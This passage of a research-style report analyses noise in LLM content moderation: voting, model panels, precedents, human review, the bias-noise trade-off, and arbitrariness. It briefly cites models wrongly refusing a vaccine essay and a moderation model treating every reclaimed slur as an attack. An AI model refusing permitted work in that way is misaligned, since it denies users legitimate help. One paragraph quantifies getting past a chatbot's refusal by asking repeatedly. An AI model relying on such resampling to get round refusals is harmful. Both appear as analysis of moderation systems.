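| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

Majority voting helps least on posts where the model's verdicts are most evenly split. If a verdict has a 0.5 chance on a single run, it still has a 0.5 chance of winning the vote, however many runs there are. Voting also makes the model's more common verdict even more likely, including when that verdict is wrong. If a post breaks the rule but the model flags it only 40% of the time, a vote of three runs flags it 35% of the time.

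This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the prompt is always the same. Xie and Alanwar found that part of the effect of sharing a prompt remains when the same posts appear in a different order across runs.

Repeated votes can't remove level noise or stable pattern noise, because every vote comes from the same model with the same leanings. They can even increase both. The table shows the effect of voting in the three-model example, where the platform assigns each post to one of the models at random. In the last column, each model votes once on every post.

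| | One run | Three runs of one model | Five runs of one model | One run of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise² | 0.0067 | 0.0125 | 0.0166 | 0 |
| Stable pattern noise² | 0.0167 | 0.0215 | 0.0249 | 0 |
| Occasion noise² | 0.1117 | 0.0889 | 0.0753 | 0.0927 |
| System noise² | 0.1350 | 0.1229 | 0.1168 | 0.0927 |
| Chance that two verdicts differ | 27.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% | 18.5% |

Voting raises the share of posts Model 1 flags from 60% to 64% and lowers Model 2's share from 40% to 36%, which widens the gap in strictness between them. With five runs, level noise² is about two and a half times its original value.

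Voting also makes it harder to get a forbidden answer by asking again. If a chatbot complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. If each answer is decided by a majority vote of three runs, the chance is still 67%.

### Panels of different models

The panel in the last column has no level or stable pattern noise because the same three models judge every post, so nobody's outcome depends on which model checks their post. A platform could remove this noise more cheaply by using Model 1 for every post. With three votes on each post, Model 1 would disagree with itself only 16% of the time, less often than the panel does.

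But every decision would then depend on Model 1's quirks. It would flag post C 65% of the time, although the other two models usually allow it. The panel flags post C 18% of the time and never flags post D, because only Model 3 ever flags it. A single model can therefore treat users consistently on the basis of its own quirks, many of which a panel would outvote.

A platform can run a panel of three for less than three times the cost of one model by skipping the third model when the first two agree, since its vote can't change the result. Models 1 and 2 disagree 28% of the time on the four posts, so the panel averages 2.28 calls per post. With the 36 harmless posts added, the average falls to 2.03. The platform still has to maintain prompts for three models and repeat its tests whenever one of them changes. Users also wait longer on disputed posts, which need a third verdict.

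The models should vote on whether to refuse a request before any of them writes a reply. Otherwise, the service pays to generate several full answers and discards most of them.

No vote corrects an error that all the models share. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of posts.

| How the errors overlap | Majority is wrong on |
|---|---|
| Each model errs independently | 10.4% of posts |
| All three are always wrong on the same 10% of posts and err independently on the rest | 13.1% |
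| All three are always wrong on the same 20% of posts | 20% |

Models from one company may share more errors because they share training data and policies. For example, all five OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write the essay on vaccines, wrongly in the researchers' view, so a panel of those models would have refused too. Choosing models from different companies may help, but measuring how much their errors overlap requires labeled cases.

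### One post per prompt and fixed versions

Prompt caching offers much of the saving that platforms get from putting many posts into one prompt. The provider stores the model's computations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them whenever another prompt begins with exactly the same text. If the policy comes first and the post last, each post can have its own prompt at little extra cost, which removes the influence of neighboring posts. The cache does not store verdicts, so the model still judges each post afresh.

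Fixing the model version keeps an update from changing verdicts without notice. The hardware and software behind a fixed version can still change, so the platform should also rerun a set of control posts, perhaps once a month. Before moving to a new version, it can run both versions on the same posts and review every verdict that differs.

### Stored precedents

A precedent store is a collection of decided posts, each with its verdict and the reason. If a new post and its context match a stored one, the software can reuse the verdict. If they are only similar, it can show the model the closest precedents along with the rule. Sharing a store among several models can reduce disagreement between them as well as variation between runs.

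Reusing a stored verdict can make a chance error permanent. Suppose spammers post the same message 200 times and the model flags it with a probability of 0.8. If the model judges each copy separately, about 40 copies stay up. If the software applies the first verdict to all the others, there is an 80% chance that all 200 come down and a 20% chance that all 200 stay up. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but the outcome for every copy depends on a single run.

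People should therefore decide the precedents, at least for close cases. A wrong precedent can also mislead the model about similar posts, much as wrong earlier labels did in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments. The search for similar posts needs testing too, because a small change in wording might retrieve different precedents and reverse the verdict. When the rule changes, someone has to review the precedents that depended on it.

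### Sending unstable cases to people

Disagreement between runs can serve as a trigger for human review. The platform runs each post several times, accepts a unanimous verdict and sends the rest to a person. The chance that a post goes to review after *n* runs is:

chance of review = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of a violation verdict | Two runs | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
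| 0.80 | 32% | 48% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Running one model twice would send 22% of the posts in the four-post example to human reviewers, but only about 2% once the 36 harmless posts are included. A platform with 100,000 such posts a day would still need more than 2,000 human reviews daily.

The bottom row shows the weakness of this trigger. If a model makes the same mistake on every run, the runs agree and nobody reviews the mistake. Suppose a model always gets 930 of 1,000 posts right, always gets 30 wrong and is evenly split on the other 40. A single run makes 50 errors on average. With two runs, reviewers see 20 of the split posts. If they decide all of those correctly, 40 errors remain, which are the 30 constant ones and 10 split posts that both runs got wrong. With five runs, about 31 errors remain, and adding more runs can't reduce the number below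 30.

Taking the second verdict from a different model catches some of these errors, because two models may consistently give opposite answers. To find errors that all the models share, the platform needs other methods, such as user appeals and human checks on a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

Reviewers are noisy too, as researchers in the Bluesky study were when they reviewed their models' disagreements. For the hardest posts, two reviewers should decide separately before they discuss the case, so that the second doesn't just follow the first. Their agreed decisions can then go into the precedent store. If one topic takes up most of the queue, as copyright might have for Larsen's models, the policy probably needs a clearer rule on it.

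### Checking the remedy on fresh posts

After introducing a remedy, the forum should repeat the audit on posts that weren't used to design it. Agreement on the original disputed posts would probably rise in a second test even if the remedy had no effect, as with Madur's disputed scenarios. A new decided example may also help only with the post that inspired it.

The sentencing researchers had to compare different years, and drug laws, caseloads and parole had also changed between them. The forum can avoid this problem by running the old and new procedures on the same fresh posts in the same week. It should run each procedure at least twice per post, repeating every vote if the procedure uses a majority, and calculate the noise components for both. If the remedy includes human review, the second run needs different reviewers who haven't seen the first decisions.

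In Hofer and colleagues' results, the judges' share of the total fell while the figure in months hardly changed, which is another reason to report the components as well as their shares. The forum should also report the percentage of posts flagged under each procedure.

The forum would need about 670 fresh posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flip rate from 22% to 16%. It would need fewer if the same posts tend to flip under both procedures. Flip rates this high are typical of borderline posts. Flips are much rarer in overall traffic, so a random sample would need to be far larger.

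## Weighing consistency against accuracy

A remedy that makes verdicts more consistent can also make a model consistently wrong. To find out whether less noise means fewer mistakes, the forum needs reference answers for at least some posts and a way to combine bias and noise into one measure of error.

### The error equation

For numerical judgments, such as prison sentences, the usual measure is the *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the judgments and the right answer. It has two parts:

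mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for a case is 5 years, and a court's judges average 7 years with a standard deviation of 3. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 2² + 3² = 13. Eliminating the bias would lower it to 9, and eliminating the noise would lower it to 4. Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important. It gives an organization that cares only about accuracy a reason to reduce noise, even if its bias stays the same.

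With yes-or-no verdicts, the squared difference is 1 when the verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the mean squared error equals the error rate. Suppose that posts A and B in the three-model example break the rule and posts C and D don't.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C | Post D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Share of verdicts that find a violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
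| Bias² | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.065 |
| Noise² | 0 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.135 |
| Error rate | 0% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The investigator has to square the bias for each post before averaging. Otherwise the average bias is zero, because the missed violations on post B and the wrongful removals on posts C and D cancel out. A forum that checked only whether the models flagged the right share of posts would miss these errors.

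If each model then always gives its more likely verdict, bias² falls to 0.056 and noise² to 0.111. The error rate therefore falls from 20% to 16.7%, though only one of the models improves.

| | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 25% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 25% |
| Model 3 | 20% | 0% |

Model 2 missed the violation in post B 60% of the time and now misses it every time. Model 1 removed the harmless post C 60% of the time and now always removes it. Model 3 was usually right about each of the four posts, so it no longer makes any errors. In general, removing occasion noise makes a model more accurate on posts it gets right more than half the time and less accurate on posts it gets wrong more than half the time.

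Numerical judgments don't have this problem, because a judge can become more consistent without changing her average prison sentence. A model can become more consistent on a post only if its average verdict moves toward 0 or 1. If its error rate on the post is *e*, its bias² is *e*² and its noise² is *e*(1 − *e*), so changing one usually changes the other. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article on Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, similarly argues that the book is wrong to treat bias and noise as independent sources of error. A model trained on flawed human decisions may repeat their flaws very consistently, which reduces noise but increases bias.

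### Unequal costs

Kahneman and his co-authors concede that the equation suits only some judgments. It works for predictions, which eventually turn out right or wrong, but not for evaluations, such as how severely to punish someone, because these have no true value from which to measure an error. Policy decisions often lack a true value too, and even where people agree on the right answer, errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm.

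Suppose the forum does have right answers, and missing a violation, such as a real threat, does five times as much harm as removing a harmless post. The table compares five ways of handling 100 posts like the four in the example, counting each wrongful removal as 1 unit of harm and each missed violation as 5.

| Procedure | Missed violations | Wrongful removals | Noise² | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
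| Original models, assigned at random | 10 | 10 | 0.135 | 60 |
| Each model settles on its likelier verdict | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.111 | 50 |
| Each model flags any post it had more than a one-in-six chance of flagging | 0 | 25 | 0.111 | 25 |
| Model 1 alone, settled on its likelier verdict | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Model 2 alone, settled on its likelier verdict | 25 | 0 | 0 | 125 |

The last two procedures have the same error rate and no noise, so they score the same on the error equation. But Model 2's errors do five times as much harm as Model 1's, and more than twice as much as those of the noisy system it would replace. If wrongful removals were the more harmful kind of error, Model 1 would do more harm than Model 2.

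The one-in-six cutoff comes from comparing expected losses. If a post has probability *P* of being a violation, the expected loss is 5*P* for allowing it and 1 − *P* for removing it. Removal has the lower expected loss when *P* is above 1/6. Using this cutoff instead of the more likely verdict leaves the noise unchanged and raises the error rate from 16.7% to 25%, but it halves the expected loss. The cutoff assumes that a model's chance of flagging a post is a good estimate of *P*, which the forum would have to check on labeled posts.

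Model 3 alone would make no errors at all, but a noise audit without right answers couldn't reveal that.

### The case for consistency in itself

Consistency matters for reasons besides accuracy. Two users who post the same joke have a claim to the same treatment, even if nobody can say whether the joke breaks the rule. Users can also adapt to a predictable rule, for example by leaving out sarcasm that they know the forum removes. Consistency also helps appeals, because if a verdict would probably have come out differently on another run, a user can win an appeal by luck without showing that the first verdict was mistaken.

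Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, make a similar argument based on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 member countries. The treaty allows limits on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary. It also guarantees equal protection and, in court, a fair and impartial hearing. A judge who flipped a coin to decide whether to suppress an article would violate these principles even if the coin gave the correct result. Gomez and colleagues argue that some moderation models make decisions in much the same way. They acknowledge that the treaty mainly binds governments, so how it applies to platforms depends on national laws and voluntary principles for business.

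To measure how often similarly accurate models disagree, researchers took the most accurate of eight popular open models for detecting toxic text and repeated its final training 40 times. They changed only the random seed, which affected the order of the training examples and some of the model's starting weights. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as the original. At least two of these copies disagreed on 34.2% of the test texts. The figure was 23.9% for 16 copies of another model.

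Describing the result as "flipping a coin" overstates the inconsistency. The 34.2% figure counts every text on which at least one of the 35 copies disagreed with the others, so it would probably rise with more copies. Two copies chosen at random disagreed on only 8.3% of texts. Gomez and colleagues also report that the typical split on the disputed texts was about 86% to 14%.

Their accuracy figures suggest that shared errors were a larger problem than disagreement between copies. On one test set, written to fool such models, the original model was wrong on about 42% of texts, while pairs of copies disagreed on 8.4%. If the copies were about as accurate as the original, both copies in a pair would be wrong on about 38% of texts. Making every copy agree would remove the arbitrariness but leave most of these errors.

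The copies also disagreed more often on texts attacking some groups than others. In the first set, at least two copies disagreed on 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of texts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues call any such gap discriminatory, whatever its cause. The gap could arise because the texts about one group are more ambiguous, but that group would still get less predictable protection. The copies also disagreed on some texts where the human annotators were unanimous, so ambiguity doesn't explain all the disagreements.

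A platform would normally install only one copy, which might give the same verdict on every run, so rerunning it wouldn't reveal the arbitrariness. The verdict would be especially hard to appeal because a user couldn't tell that another equally accurate copy would have allowed the post.

Noise can also look like discrimination. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines how three models chose remedies for consumer complaints after two other models had rewritten each complaint in the style of different personas. In the model that returned probabilities, the personas' consistent effects accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, the order of the options and chance. An audit with one version per persona could easily have mistaken this variation for profiling.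 The 1.6% may still matter, because a consistent disadvantage adds up over many complaints while chance variation tends to cancel out.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer or lender whose algorithm selects people poorly mostly defeats its own purposes, and they see no general duty to pursue one's own goals efficiently. Rejecting someone for their race is wrong because it is discrimination, not because it is arbitrary.

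They also examine the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. It could mean applying the same rule to everyone, which an algorithm normally does. It could also mean that the rule should treat two equally good candidates alike. Failing to do so shows that the rule is bad at finding good candidates, a complaint they have already rejected.

The argument is weaker for content moderation, partly because of its own exceptions. It allows that an employer may wrong applicants by ignoring criteria it announced or invited them to rely on. Platforms publish rules and expect users to follow them, so a user can complain that the platform broke its word when it removes a harmless post. A language model that gives different verdicts on identical posts also fails the simplest version of the like-cases principle, which requires applying a rule the same way each time.

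Creel and Hellman object when the same arbitrary exclusion applies to a person everywhere. A candidate rejected by one employer for enjoying puns can apply elsewhere, but may never find a job if every employer uses the same screening software with that bias. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making these decisions less uniform, including by adding some randomness, which conflicts with the goal of reducing noise.

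### One model everywhere

An example with five platforms shows the conflict. Each platform makes the wrong decision on 10% of posts. They can all use the same model, which gives a post the same verdict everywhere, or they can use five models whose errors are independent.

| | One shared model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless post comes down on all five platforms | 10% | 0.001% |
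| A harmful post stays up on at least one platform | 10% | 41% |

Each platform makes the same number of errors whether or not the models are independent. Independent models almost guarantee that a harmless post can appear somewhere, but they also mean that one platform may accept a harmful post that another rejected. That tradeoff may be acceptable for crude jokes but not for bomb-making instructions.

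In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared algorithms, mainly in hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whether or not firms share an algorithm. A candidate who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, once the first firm has hired its top candidate. They concede that this argument fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Moderation works much like that because allowing one post doesn't take a place from another, so a shared moderation model can increase the number of people who are shut out everywhere.

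Some of their other points do apply to content moderation. Discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many. They also accept that several different algorithms together can hold more information than one, and suggest keeping that advantage by combining them into a single system. They aren't sure this is practical in hiring, but in content moderation it can be as simple as taking a vote. In the three-model example, a panel in which each model votes once is wrong 13% of the time, compared with 20% for a randomly assigned model, and it is also less noisy, so consistency and accuracy don't always conflict.

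Using models from different companies gives less protection than the independent case in the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' answers correlate more with one another than with the truth. The problem is worse among models from the same company and among larger models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally accurate models that disagree, cites evidence that systems can produce the same outcomes even if they share only some components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points to a metric, introduced by Bommasani and colleagues, that measures the extent to which separate systems reject the same individuals.

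A platform can offer a second chance without making its first verdicts random. If appeals go to a person or a different model that isn't shown the first verdict, a wrongly removed post has a real chance of being restored. Some people will win appeals they should have lost, but the platform can limit that by reviewing appeals more carefully than it makes first decisions.

### Steady verdicts on reclaimed slurs

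Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit shows how models can be uniformly wrong. The posts in the audit used three slurs, sometimes as attacks and sometimes to express pride or friendship within the community concerned. The models' explanations barely changed between runs, but their verdicts agreed poorly with those of annotators from the communities. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where zero is the agreement expected by chance.

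About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system had a kappa below zero. If the annotators are right, the errors most affect Black users who use the word among themselves, and rerunning the models would mostly repeat those errors.

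However, the annotators' answers are open to challenge. At least five people labeled each post, and Chance and Chang used the majority verdict even when the annotators disagreed. The annotators also assumed that the post's author belonged to the community. The prompt with definitions included this assumption, but the basic prompt did not. Some of the disagreement between the models and the annotators therefore comes from asking them different questions.

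The fuller prompt made the verdicts of Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate, so the missing assumption isn't the whole explanation. The prompt's definitions also changed the models' explanations more reliably than their decisions. All the models repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and their explanations for the three slurs became more alike. An auditor who measured only the similarity of explanations would have seen an improvement.

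Chance and Chang's evidence supports both sides of the argument about consistency. They object that a user's treatment depends heavily on which company's model the platform uses. But moving every platform to the steadiest model would not help if that model were WildGuard, which by their count treated every reclaimed use as an attack. They recommend sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers. The sample has only 300 English posts. Most of the models are from 2024, so newer systems may do better.

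Posts like these also show why some disagreement is reasonable. Two people can know the rule and the community and still read a post differently, much as the reviewers in Majumdar and colleagues' study often could not agree on which model's decision was better. An audit can measure how often the outcome depends on chance, but it can't treat either reading as an error. The platform still has to choose a reading or decide to tolerate both.

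### An average of judges as the right answer

When there is no right answer, researchers sometimes measure accuracy against the average human judgment. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study takes this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

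The error equation shows why this test favors any consistent decision-maker. Suppose the judges' average sentence is 8 years with a standard deviation of 3. Measured against their own average, the judges have no bias by definition, and their mean squared error is 3² = 9. A model that always answers 10 years has an error of 2² = 4, so it scores better even though it is always two years too harsh by the judges' standard.

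The comparison can reverse if the right sentence differs from the average. If the right sentence were 5 years, the judges' error would be 3² + 3² = 18 and the model's would be 5² = 25. At 12 years, the judges' error would be 25 and the model's would be 4. The study argues that a model that beats the judges on this minimal standard is closer to any plausible right answer, but that holds only if the judges as a group aren't biased in the wrong direction.

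The finding on disparity is more secure because it doesn't depend on there being a right answer, but its meaning still depends on which kinds of variation the comparison includes. Repeated answers from one model contain only occasion noise, while the answers of 123 judges also contain level noise and pattern noise. For a court system that might use any of the three models, the comparison should also include the differences between them.

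### Rules, standards and sympathy

A *rule* settles cases in advance, as in "remove every post that contains this word". A *standard* states the aim and leaves more to judgment, as in "remove demeaning posts". Rules usually produce less noise, but they can give bad results in cases their writers didn't foresee, such as a post that uses a reclaimed slur.

Opponents of mandatory sentencing guidelines often make this point. Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun wrote in a 1994 death penalty case that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness". Grunwald (2015), in *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, tested the idea with simulated sentences. Grunwald assumed that sentences varied but averaged out to the ideal one before any guideline applied. This assumption favors Blackmun, because any guideline that shifts the average then adds bias. The simulated guidelines moved the average away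 from the ideal but narrowed the spread. In many plausible cases, they reduced the average distance between individual sentences and the ideal.

For example, suppose judges' sentences average the ideal length, with a standard deviation of 3 years. If a guideline cuts the standard deviation to 2 years but makes the average sentence a year too harsh, the mean squared error still falls from 9 to 5. This argument works for the length of a prison term or an account suspension, but less easily for the decision to remove a post, because yes-or-no verdicts on a given post can err in only one direction. If they are unbiased, they are all correct and there is no noise to remove.

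In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how strictly a model follows legal rules. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students had responded much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

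Their 2026 experiment tested GPT-5 on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, a question with clearer legal answers. Some versions of the case supplied a fixed rule and others a more open standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges made errors under both the rule and the standard. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but chance could explain that difference. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave that April, also describes the judges' outcomes as inconsistent.

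Posner thinks the models' consistency may be a weakness as well as a strength. He noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a columnist who saw the judges' response to sympathy as either human fallibility or superior wisdom. The experiments can't show which view is correct, because the two views differ on what the right ruling is. If a judge should only apply the law, sympathy produces errors, but if a judge should also temper the law, a model that ignores sympathy is wrong every time the two conflict.

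The results suggest that a platform can't assume an open standard will make a model flexible. GPT-5 applied the open standard as uniformly as the fixed rule. If the forum wants to make allowances, for example for a user who lashes out after months of abuse, it should write them into the policy and test them, or leave those cases to people.

Posner also wants people to decide the cases that could go either way. He would rather have "a human to flip the coin", because others can then argue with the decision. He doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones behind its decision. Human explanations can mislead too, but a person can answer questions about a decision and take responsibility for it.

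### Setting an acceptable level of noise

Decisions with no noise can all be wrong in the same way, so a limit on noise should depend on the kind of post and the consequences. The model-railway forum could set this limit in six steps, before its managers see the audit's results.

1. **Separate settled posts from contested ones.** Several moderators label a sample independently. Where nearly all of them agree, the forum treats their verdict as the right answer. It doesn't calculate an error rate for the rest.
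2. **Put a price on errors.** The managers decide how many wrongful removals would be as bad as one missed violation. For settled posts, they then look for the procedure with the lowest total cost, even if another has less noise.
3. **Look for repeated errors.** Before using votes or a lower temperature, the forum lists the settled posts on which each model is wrong in more than half of its runs. If many involve one topic or group of users, it rewrites the rule or sends those posts to people.
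4. **Choose a limit for contested posts.** A reasonable starting point is how often two moderators disagree on the same posts. The limit should be lower when a verdict can lead to a permanent ban than when it only adds a warning label.
5. **Translate the limits into affected posts.** Suppose the forum accepts disagreement between two runs on 10% of contested posts, which make up 8% of its traffic, and on 1% of all others. That allows 1.7% overall, or about 1,700 of every 100,000 posts. If the forum finds this too many, it tightens the limits.
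6. **Decide how many extra errors consistency is worth.** In the three-model example, replacing random assignment with a steady Model 1 lowers the chance that two verdicts on a post differ from 27% to zero, but raises the error rate from 20% to 25%. If the two kinds of error cost the same, that is worthwhile only if avoiding one such disagreement matters at least a fifth as much as avoiding one error. The forum should also check whether a panel would improve both figures.
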